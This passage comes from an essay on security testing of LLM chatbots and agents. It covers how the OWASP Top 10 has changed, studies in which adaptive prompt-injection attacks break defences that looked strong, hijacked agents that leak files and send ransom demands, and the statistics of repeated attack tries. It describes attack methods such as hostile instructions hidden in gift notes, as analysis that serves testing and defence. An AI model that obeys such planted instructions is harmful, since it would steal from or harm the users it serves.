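Three of the four arguments (comparison, vocabulary and omissions) mostly concern the parts of the job that testers were willing to standardise. The fourth, the argument for a minimum, concerns the attack itself. The 2016 study offers less support for this argument, and its evidence on the point is also weaker because the researchers expected hostility to technical standards and chose to focus on other matters.

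The testers made an exception for emerging markets, where they agreed that published methods play a key role by educating clients and creating a rough common practice, though they wanted practitioners to write the methods. In unfamiliar settings such as industrial control systems, where testers knew of no public methods, some firms stretched the definitions of what they were selling. Testing LLM applications looks like an emerging market too, since OWASP released the first version of its guide only in November 2025. By the testers' reasoning, a guide is most useful now and will matter less as firms develop their own methods.

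### When the alternative is no test

Critics often compare a checklist test with the work of a good red team. Microsoft can afford such a team, but a shop with two developers may not. For many small firms the realistic choice is between a checklist and nothing, so a checklist that finds one serious fault is a clear improvement. The shop may not even need an outside tester. OWASP's guide is free and names software developers among its intended readers, so one of the shop's developers could work through the most relevant tests.

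The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme applies similar reasoning to ordinary computer security. It aims to give organisations, especially small ones, a basic level of protection. Applicants for the lower certificate fill in a self-assessment form, and those seeking the higher one also have an outsider scan their systems. The people Knowles and colleagues interviewed widely applauded the scheme's aim but were confused about how it worked, and some testers doubted that its ambiguous testing guidelines could produce consistent results.

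A limited test may lead to a better one later. Knowles and colleagues think that clients come to understand these services largely by buying them repeatedly, for example once a year. A shop that has been through one checklist test might ask the next tester about gift notes.

The strength of this argument depends on how many firms would otherwise skip testing. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that 69 percent of penetration testing providers already use AI, but this figure covers the testers' own tools and doesn't show how many companies have their AI products tested.

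The argument also assumes that the client behaves no more recklessly after the test than before it. A shop that has tested nothing might keep its chatbot away from refunds out of caution, but let it handle them once it has passed ten tests. Small firms may be especially prone to this. In the 2016 study, smaller clients had the highest opinion of the reports they received, while larger ones, which typically had more technical staff, saw more variation in quality. The smaller clients may have happened to get better testers, but they may also have been less able to spot a poor report. The case for a checklist over no test is strongest when a firm will launch the same product with the same permissions either way, because then every fault that the checklist finds and the firm repairs is a gain.

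## Do fixed guides fall behind the attacks?

Critics who call a testing guide out of date may mean that its categories miss some of the ways AI products now fail, or that the attack inputs testers use with it no longer work on current products while newer attacks do. Both happen, but inputs go out of date much faster than categories. Most of the categories in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications have lasted since 2023, and the project wrote up at least one important new attack within months. Researchers have also designed attacks for particular systems that stopped nearly everything in a standard collection, and those attacks worked most of the time.

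A tester can therefore work from this year's list and still learn very little about the product, if the inputs are last year's.

### How long new attacks took to reach a list

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*, Steve Wilson, a software security executive, wrote version 0.1 of OWASP's list alone over a weekend in spring 2023 because nobody had published a comprehensive resource. Five weeks after announcing the project, OWASP had recruited more than 370 people, who kept half of Wilson's entries and replaced the rest (OWASP, 2023). Their draft, version 0.5, is dated 1 July 2023.

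The table compares the month researchers first described each of three attacks with the date it appeared in an OWASP document. One attack has two rows because it appeared in the list long before it appeared in the testing guide.

| Attack | First public description | OWASP document | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Top 10, draft 0.5, July 2023 | Just over 4 months |
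| Indirect prompt injection, as a numbered test | February 2023 | *AI Testing Guide*, November 2025 | About 33 months |
| Adversarial suffix (a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply) | July 2023 | Top 10, 2025 edition, November 2024 | At most 16 months |
| Inputs designed to use up computing power | June 2020 | Top 10, draft 0.5, July 2023 | About 37 months |

OWASP was quick to cover indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in February 2023, in a paper on compromising real products through the data they read. OWASP (2023) linked to that paper in its July draft and gave examples that still look current, such as a résumé with hidden instructions that get a model to recommend the candidate. OWASP also advised developers to keep outside text separate from the user's request and to get the user's approval before the product changes anything. A shop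 that followed that advice in 2023 would have done much to protect its customers from malicious instructions in gift notes.

However, a list entry isn't a test, and OWASP didn't publish a numbered test for indirect injection until the *AI Testing Guide*, more than two years later. Testers already had AgentDojo and other research tools by then, but anyone who relied on the guide alone would have started late.

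The 37 months for resource-draining inputs overstate how slow OWASP was. For most of that time there was no list to update, and once the project began, its members added the attack within a few weeks. Adversarial suffixes are a better measure of how quickly an existing list catches up. Researchers published them weeks after the July draft, and OWASP (2024) included a scenario about them in its November 2024 edition. The delay was at most sixteen months, since either of the two editions released in between could have covered them first.

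Three attacks are too few to establish a typical lag. The real lags may also be a little longer than the publication dates indicate, since an attacker may use a trick before anyone writes a paper about it. Still, with a delay of some months to a year or so, a list revised every year or two won't miss many *types* of attack for long.

### Old names with new contents

The categories have been stable. The next table shows each 2026 entry's rank in three editions, based on a mapping by Respan, which sells red-teaming software.

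| Entry (2026 name) | October 2023 | November 2024 ("2025" edition) | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | none | 7 | 8 |
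| Vector and embedding weaknesses | none | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Eight of the ten entries go back to 2023, though OWASP has renamed several of them. The 2025 edition added an entry on weaknesses in search indexes, which many products had come to depend on. It also added one on leaks of a product's hidden instructions, because incidents had shown developers that they couldn't count on those instructions staying secret. To make room, OWASP folded model theft into another entry and split up the one on badly designed plugins. The 2026 edition kept all ten entries and reordered eight.

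A tester with a three-year-old copy would therefore still look in mostly the right places, but might look for the old version of each problem. The entry on unbounded consumption was originally called "denial of service", in which an attacker overloads the system. The 2026 entry focuses on cost, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that an attacker can now trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. Invicti, which sells security testing software, adds that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because a single request can set off a long series of tool calls.

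The shop's tester checked this item by sending one very long message. A better test today might be a short, ordinary-looking question that makes the chatbot look up the same order again and again while the shop pays for every step. The tester could tick the same row of the checklist after either test.

Other entries have grown in the same way. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and instructions that a product saves to its memory and follows in later conversations. Hidden context exposure, which used to cover the developer's instructions, now also covers descriptions of the product's tools. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover all of this material and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. The shop's tester asked the chatbot for its instructions but didn't ask what inputs its refund tool accepts, which would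 be more useful to a thief.

OWASP deliberately put these developments inside existing entries. Respan reports that the project's leaders thought adding many thin categories would have fragmented the list for no gain, though they conceded that real incidents had occurred before the list had a place for these risks. Keeping the list to ten entries makes it easier to remember and use, but someone who reads only the headings can't see how much the entries have changed.

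The list's scope has also narrowed in one respect. In December 2025 OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which a model uses tools, keeps memories and acts with some independence. OWASP now treats the LLM list as covering models used as a component of a larger product, and advises people to read both. A support chatbot that issues refunds is a borderline case, so a tester could honestly claim to have tested it "against the OWASP Top 10" after using only one of the two relevant lists.

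### What 7,714 incidents changed

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks by asking practitioners. For the new edition, it also checked their votes against recorded incidents. ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed Wilson, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to consider in the decision.

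The votes still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders worried that a single noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted the incidents to shift an entry when they differed widely from the votes, but not to rewrite the list.

Unbounded consumption rose furthest, from tenth place to sixth. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third as more companies gave their products tools and permissions, and votes and incidents both supported the higher ranking. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP had widened its scope. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the fall was relative, since everything above it had become more urgent.

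The gap between the vote and the incidents was widest for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. It ended up seventh, two places higher than before. Practitioners may have been thinking of a chatbot that gives a customer a wrong answer. In newer products, other software may act on the wrong answer before a person sees it.

Prompt injection stayed first on OWASP's list, although by incident count alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

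Defences could plausibly explain the low count of prompt injection incidents, but this is hard to test, because the count would also be low if few attackers were trying. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks companies blocked, or how often attackers succeeded against products with few defences. The count may also be low because of how incidents are classified. People who write up an incident often know only the result, such as a leaked address or an unauthorised refund, and not that prompt injection caused it. If the classifiers filed such cases under leaks or excessive agency, prompt injection would look rarer than it is.

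The weights would have protected its place in any case. If OWASP had put the two scores on a common scale and added them using those weights, an entry with the top vote and no incidents would still get three-quarters of the maximum score. A rival with a perfect incident score would need two-thirds of the top vote to tie with it.

Incident data can make a guide more realistic but not more current, because new attacks appear in the data only after they have hurt somebody. OWASP uses votes to anticipate harm, so the votes arguably deserve more weight than incident data in a list meant to warn people. But the list's rankings would be a poor basis for deciding how much testing to give each entry. A shop whose chatbot can't issue refunds, for example, should worry less about excessive agency than its third place suggests.

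### The trouble with LLM06

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the numbers change when the ranks do. People use these numbers as shorthand in contracts, test reports and questionnaires. LLM06 has had four meanings in just over three years. It meant permission issues in the July 2023 draft, sensitive information disclosure in October 2023, excessive agency in the 2025 edition, and now unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

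A large retailer might want to list the shop's products on its own site and send the shop a security questionnaire written in 2025. To find out whether the chatbot has more power than it needs, the retailer asks whether it has passed an independent test for LLM06. The shop's new report shows a pass beside LLM06, so the shop truthfully answers yes. But that pass is based on one very long message, and neither company has any reason to notice that the test didn't check the chatbot's powers.

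OWASP's own documents avoid this confusion by adding the year, as in "LLM06:2025". It starts when somebody drops the year, so Respan advises testers to record which edition their findings refer to. The 2026 edition also names the version of each outside framework it maps to, so that the mappings stay accurate as those frameworks change.

Writing out the name of the risk would be simpler still. Defenders hope that a shared vocabulary will let clients compare tests over time. OWASP's numbers make that harder because they serve both as a ranking, which is supposed to change as the evidence changes, and as identifiers, which are useful only if they stay the same.

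### An old collection against a new model

Outdated inputs weaken a test more than outdated headings do. CAISI demonstrated this in a test with the UK AI Security Institute, published in January 2025. They tested an AI agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and has since replaced several times. At the time, the model was among the best at resisting planted instructions, according to results from AgentDojo, the simulated test environment that CAISI used.

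The strongest attack in the existing collection succeeded against the model in 11 percent of cases. CAISI and its British colleagues then devised new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office, and tested them on other office tasks that they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases.

Holding tasks back matters because an attack might succeed on the tasks used to develop it through some quirk in those tasks, whereas success on the held-back tasks suggests a weakness in the model. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. CAISI concluded that attackers might succeed without detailed knowledge of the product they were attacking, and repeated attempts raised success further in some of its tests.

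This is a problem for a company like the shop, which rents its model. An attacker can rent the same model, practise on an invented shop, and use only the finished attack on the real chatbot. The shop's logs would show very little of the practice.

The 11 and 81 percent figures combine two effects, one of which is the age of the attacks. The new Sonnet was much better than its predecessor at resisting previously tested attacks, so a team that upgraded its model and reran last year's collection would have seen a large and real improvement against those attacks. But that result would be little evidence of how the agent handles attacks outside the collection, and nobody could tell how much safer the upgrade had made the agent overall without also trying the new attacks on the old model.

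The other effect is fit. CAISI's team designed the new attacks specifically for this model, which gave them an advantage over any collection that wasn't, however recent. Frequent revision therefore keeps a collection current without making it better suited to a particular chatbot.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

A larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October. Its fourteen authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, as well as Schulhoff, the organiser of HackAPrompt. The study examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero.

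Those developers had usually tested their defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly tries something, sees how well it worked, and changes it. They had four methods: one that uses the model's internal workings to calculate promising changes, one that trains a second model to write attacks, one that repeatedly keeps the best attacks and varies them, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to beat it, and they checked by hand that the successful attacks hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring.

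| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | How adaptive attacks did |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (three defences) | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request, or adds a protective prompt | Succeeded in over 95 percent of cases |
| Training on known attacks (three) | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | Succeeded in 96 to 100 percent |
| Filters (four) | A separate program screens what goes into or comes out of the model | Succeeded in over 90 percent for three filters, 71 percent for the fourth |
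| Hidden checks (two) | Looks for signs that outside text has hijacked the model, by means the attacker isn't supposed to know | Succeeded in 76 percent for one, or 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked; against the other, made the model do the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy |

Two of the defences that add instructions let through as little as 1 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo's standard collection, but over 95 percent of the adaptive ones. For one of the trained models, the rate rose from 2 percent to 96. Nasr and colleagues warn that the percentages aren't comparable between defences, because the team followed each developer's own test procedure. Within each defence, however, the percentages can be used to compare what its developers had measured with what a determined attacker achieved.

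People did better than software. In a direct comparison on selected cases, the evolving attacks succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants, who had only limited information about the systems, collectively broke every case. The participants succeeded 265 times against one of the instruction defences and 123 times against the filters at their strictest setting.

Many of the successful attacks looked harmless. One that got past a filter read like a routine note about office policy. A stricter filter that blocked such notes would also block many legitimate ones, and the filters in the study already raised more false alarms than other defences.

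The study bears only indirectly on checklist testing, because none of the twelve defences was a shop's chatbot and nobody in the study followed OWASP's guide. But the developers of these defences were specialists with every reason to do the work well, and they still mistook a good score on known attacks for general resistance. A tester who runs a stock collection of attacks against the shop's chatbot and reports that 1 percent succeeded makes the same inference. Nasr and colleagues go further and say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public collections are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

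They also think the people testing LLMs have largely forgotten a lesson the field learned about a decade ago. Researchers who studied attacks on image recognition came to distrust fixed tests after variants of simple attacks had repeatedly broken defences published at leading conferences.

### Who spends that much effort on a shop?

Defenders of guides can reply that all this describes the worst case, as Nasr and colleagues say themselves. They assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. Some of their attackers also had help that an outsider wouldn't get. For instance, their software for attacking filters received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision.

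Attacks can take considerable effort. One well-known method from 2023 takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string. A shop whose chatbot usually gets a few hundred messages a day would have a good chance of noticing that many queries, and few people would make that much effort for a refund on a toaster.

Nasr and colleagues answer that a defence isn't secure if an ordinary cluster of processors can beat it in a day. That is the right standard for a defence that its developers recommend to everybody, including banks and hospitals. A shop might reasonably accept a weaker defence if it knows how weak it is. Budgets also matter less than they seem to, because the human participants succeeded through creativity and persistence, and CAISI's attacks carried over from one setting to another without anyone redoing the work.

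Another reply is that most real attackers reuse known tricks. If so, old inputs are still useful because they imitate the attackers a small company is most likely to meet. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks and are worth having as one layer among several. But they didn't study how common such attackers are, and OWASP's incident record counts harms without rating the skill of the people who caused them. The reply is probably correct for the shop today. It is less reassuring over time, because somebody who works out a clever attack can post it online for others to reuse.

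Both replies justify keeping the old collection, since a failure on it still counts and takes little effort to find, but neither shows that a clean result is evidence that the shop would withstand someone willing to spend an afternoon attacking it specifically.

### Revising more often

Guides could also be updated more often. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) describes a revision that dealt with 35 suggestions and came out about two months after version 1.0. The intervals have since lengthened, to thirteen months before the 2025 edition and more than twenty before the 2026 one. This may be because the guide has matured and its categories needed fewer corrections, but it doesn't suggest that revisions will speed up.

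Some guides can be updated without a new edition. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, for example, belongs to a guide that its contributors edit in an online repository, with an edit link on every page. CAISI's staff needed only several days to repair and extend AgentDojo. Collections of inputs are easier to update than rankings, since adding an attack doesn't change the meaning of the ones already there.

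Frequently revising a list, however, makes older reports harder to compare with new ones, and each renumbering leaves more questionnaires referring to the wrong entries. Publishing a collection of new attacks also starts to make it less useful for testing, as BIML warned about benchmarks.

It probably makes sense to revise a guide's categories and its test inputs at different speeds. Categories can wait a year or two without much harm. Inputs need replacing far more often, and some should be written for the product under test, which no publisher can do in advance. In CAISI's test, the success rate of the new attacks was 70 percentage points higher than that of the old ones. Nobody has separated how much of that gap was due to the old attacks' age and how much to their fit with the target, so it is unclear how much of it faster updates would close.

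### Newer models and safer surroundings

The models in these studies are now old, and developers have kept working on resistance to prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2026 that models were improving but that attackers' techniques were improving faster. Wilson has followed the field from the start and is worth listening to, but this is an expert's impression, not a measurement. Wilson also said that when the list began, people thought developers could largely prevent prompt injection, as they can SQL injection, but they no longer think so.

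That is why OWASP tells designers to plan for a model that gets fooled. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the identity software company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that this moves the problem to a layer that security teams can control. A model's permissions can be held constant even though its behavior is unpredictable. Hayes said that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, the result is a log entry instead of a breach.

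This approach would also keep tests useful for longer. If the shop puts the thirty-day limit in the refund program, a tester can send that program a request for a forty-day-old order and see whether it refuses, without needing the latest jailbreak. The same test will work just as well in five years, unless the shop changes its returns policy. Much of what a tester checks in ordinary software is like this, which helps explain why old testing guides for websites are still useful.

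Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, is less keen on containment. He agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but fears that companies will respond by adding one approval step after another. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because it works out what to do afresh each time, and that an agent with too little freedom can't find and repair its own faults. He would rather companies detected failures quickly and let the system adapt.

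Permissions also can't stop every attack. In the hostile gift note example, the recipient is logged in and allowed to change the delivery address on the order, so if the note gets the chatbot to send the parcel somewhere else, the order system receives a permitted request from a legitimate customer. A confirmation message to the recipient might catch this, if they read it. Otherwise the shop is relying on the model to recognise the note as an attack, and a tester will have to write new notes to find out whether it does.

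## What a pass means when the system answers differently each time

When the shop's tester plants a new gift note and the chatbot ignores the instructions in it, the chatbot might still obey the same note next time. The shop needs to know how often the note would work if somebody kept sending it, and a single try is very weak evidence of that.

### Why the same input gets different answers

At each step, an LLM assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. If a chatbot's reply to a hostile request starts with "Sorry" 97 percent of the time and "Sure" 3 percent of the time, about one reply in 33 will start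 with "Sure" and will probably go on to comply with the request.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most, but not all, of this variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

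The answers differ because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so the chatbot's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, although in a separate speed test the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

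Rounding seldom turns a refusal into a harmful answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared three small models' replies under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51 percent of the safety verdicts changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which put the rate at about 0.16 percent. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) helps explain the low rate. Hardware has a negligible effect on a token's probability when that probability is close to 0 or 1, and a large effect when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can therefore change a borderline answer, but a firm refusal will usually stay a refusal.

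Products also change between tests. AI companies often let customers request a model either by a dated version, which stays the same, or by a general name, which switches to the newest version. If the shop uses the general name, its chatbot may be running on a different model a week after the test without anyone there noticing. The same open model can also perform differently at different hosting companies, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), probably because some format prompts differently or round the model's numbers more coarsely.

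Repeating a test helps account for variation from sampling and rounding, but not for model updates, because results from the old version may not hold for the new one. For that reason, OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product, and to rerun the tests regularly.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose an attack works with probability *p* on each try, regardless of the results of the other tries. Each try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

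Suppose that for each of the ten items on the shop's list, the tester's attack would work 1 percent of the time. If the tester tries each attack once, the chance that all ten fail and the shop gets the same clean table is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. A thief who tries one of those attacks 300 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, of succeeding at least once.

Whether a thief could realistically make 300 tries depends on the route. Tries through the chat window are free, and at ten a day they would take a month and hardly stand out. Each try through a gift note requires buying a gift. A thief who can afford only five gifts has about a 5 percent chance of success with the same attack, but could improve those odds by first finding a better attack on a rented copy of the model.

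The tester has to work backward from a run of clean tries to *p*. If the attack works with probability *p*, *n* clean tries in a row happen with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would produce the run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

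| Clean tries | 95 percent upper bound on *p* | What the tester may say about this attack | Thief's chance in 300 tries if *p* is at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | It doesn't work practically every time | Practically certain |
| 10 | 26% | It probably works less than about one time in four | Practically certain |
| 100 | 3.0% | It probably works less than about one time in 33 | 99.99% |
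| 1,000 | 0.30% | It probably works less than about one time in 330 | 59% |

The first row describes each of the shop's ten passes. One clean try doesn't rule out an attack that works nine times out of ten, since that attack would still fail 10 percent of the time.

The last column shows the worst case that the tester's evidence leaves open. The true *p* may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But to assure the shop that a thief with 300 tries has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 17,500 clean tries, or roughly 58 for each try the thief gets. Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so if the ten items are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 40 percent.

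Short runs mislead people in practice. *TRAP* (2026) reports tests of an attack that replays tool results to AI agents. In one setup the attack failed in all ten trials, but when the researchers extended the run to 30 trials, it succeeded in two, or 7 percent. They reasonably describe that rate as still low compared with their other setups, but at that rate an attacker with 30 tries would have a nearly 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of 7 percent, or even 25.

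### Five hijacking tasks, 25 tries each

The formula assumes one fixed *p* and independent tries, but a government test shows how far real results can depart from those assumptions. After working to improve AgentDojo, CAISI picked five things that hidden instructions might make an AI agent do. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to pass on a login code. In the worst, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals, and send the user a ransom demand.

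With one attempt at each attack, the average success rate was 57 percent. CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80 percent.

The rise supports the critics, since trying each attack only once would have understated the danger. But the formula predicts a much bigger rise. If every attack had worked 57 percent of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries would be 1 − 0.43^25, or more than 99.9999 percent. So the attacks must have had different chances of success, or the tries weren't independent.

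In CAISI's results, the chances did differ by task, with some attacks succeeding well over 57 percent of the time and others much less often. Such differences could produce the published averages. Suppose half of the attacks always work, a fifth never do, and the remaining 30 percent work a little less than one time in four. A single attempt then succeeds 57 percent of the time on average. After 25 attempts, nearly all of that last 30 percent have worked at least once, so the average is 80 percent and further attempts would add almost nothing.

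Tries may also depend on each other. Some software stores a reply and reuses it when the same input arrives again, in which case 25 tries amount to one. In cases like this, the bounds in the table are too optimistic. A product with a memory may treat the second attempt differently because it has kept something from the first.

Putting an average *p* into the formula therefore exaggerates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. The shop's tester needs a separate rate for each attack in each situation. Separate rates are also more useful because, as CAISI points out, the tasks differ greatly in the harm they do. A low success rate for stealing a user's files may be a bigger problem than a high one for sending a harmless email, and an average over both hides this.

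In other ways the formula understates the danger. It assumes an attacker who repeatedly sends the same message, but a purpose-built attack can do much better, as CAISI's jump from 11 to 81 percent shows. OWASP also warns that a chatbot's resistance to a single message doesn't predict its resistance over a long conversation, and that a safety limit that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A test of long conversations therefore has to count each whole conversation as one try.

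### How often one try gives the usual answer

The hijacking attacks in CAISI's test worked more often than not. By contrast, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026, updated in October) examines models that refuse most of the time. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model received each request in 20 settings, which combined four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sampling software's random choices). Another model classified each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

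Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one verdict across the 20 settings. Some of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged answer, which may not matter much. When Larsen used only two verdicts, the average share of requests that changed fell from 25 percent to 18 percent if partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11 percent if they counted as refusals. Larsen also counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same verdict. The unstable requests were mostly ones where people might disagree about the harm. They included 89 percent of the requests for copyrighted text and none of the requests about self-harm.

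For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single reply got the same verdict as the majority of the larger sample.

| Replies per request | All 20 settings | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 97.8% | not applicable | not applicable |

The usual answer is the wrong standard for a security test, so the top row is weak support for quick tests even though one try gives that answer at least nine times out of ten. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, the majority verdict is "refused" and any single refusal counts as correct, yet an attacker making that request succeeds 15 percent of the time. The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated because the single reply is part of the sample that decides the majority, and at a fixed temperature that sample has only five replies.

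Larsen also calculated how many tries an attacker would need. Out of 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once. For half of those, an attacker could expect to need no more than two tries. This estimate probably makes the typical weak spot look easier to find than it is, since 20 replies will usually miss a request that works one time in a hundred.

The study has several limits, most of which Larsen acknowledges. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the models companies usually rent for a product, and larger models may be more consistent. The requests were direct, without any jailbreak, and the models had no developer's instructions. The judge was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of those requests,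 so at least nine of the model's 81 changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. The figure of 18 to 28 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often the shop's chatbot would waver.

Larsen recommends low temperatures for products where safety is critical. A low temperature makes replies more consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong. Larsen's models fully complied least often at temperature 1, possibly because their replies became less coherent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that one open model's failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8, while the rates of three others stayed roughly the same. The shop should test at whatever temperature its chatbot uses.

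### Hundreds and thousands of tries

Broadwater borrowed the idea of stress testing from engineers who run electronic parts hot to make them fail sooner. Four models answered about 90 safety prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times each. For every model, repetition reduced the share of prompts with no failures, and failures appeared in many risk categories that had looked safe. The estimated failure rates stabilized after 20 to 50 replies per prompt, which makes the method practical. However, a stable average does not rule out rare failures, since 50 clean replies to one prompt only put an upper bound of about 6 percent on its failure rate.

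Broadwater also suggests forecasting failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of requests. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer about the warranty 1 percent of the time and twenty customers a day ask about it, the shop will misinform somebody about every five days, even with no attacker involved.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When the models answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, all but one gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6 percent of the requests. When they answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose by a factor of 6 to 60.

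A tester can't run 10,000 tries of everything, so it would help to predict the result of a long run from a short one. One method is to try each attack 100 times, take its observed rate as its *p*, and apply the formula to each attack separately. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, checked this method against 1,000 real tries on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge. The predictions missed by 12 percentage points on average and were too low in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the other, both the prediction and the true figure were 100 percent.

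The predictions are too low because of the attacks that never worked in the short run. An attack that fails in all 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never work, although its true rate could be as high as 3 percent. Some of these attacks succeed between the hundredth try and the thousandth. Using one average rate for all attacks makes the predictions too high, as happened with CAISI's tasks.

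Feng and colleagues instead assume that the rates are spread across the requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, alpha and beta. They estimate both from the short run. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−alpha) as the number of tries *N* grows. If 60 percent of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 tries and alpha is 0.4, then about 40 percent of the remaining requests will still not have succeeded after 1,000 tries, so the share that has succeeded rises to about 84 percent. This method reduced the average error from 12 points to under 2.

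The shop couldn't easily do the same with ten items. Feng and colleagues had 159 requests, and their error grew from 1.7 to 2.9 points when they used only 40. They also note that the fitted numbers describe one set of requests under one method of attack, and may change with either. The main lesson for a small test is that resistance falls slowly and unevenly over repeated tries, so a tester should be wary of using 100 clean tries to promise the same result over 1,000.

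### Repetition makes the judge's mistakes add up

Running each item many times can produce false failures, because even a judge that rarely errs will make some mistakes in a large enough sample. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one out of 100. A tester who ran each item 100 times and failed it after a single flagged reply would fail most items on a perfectly safe product.

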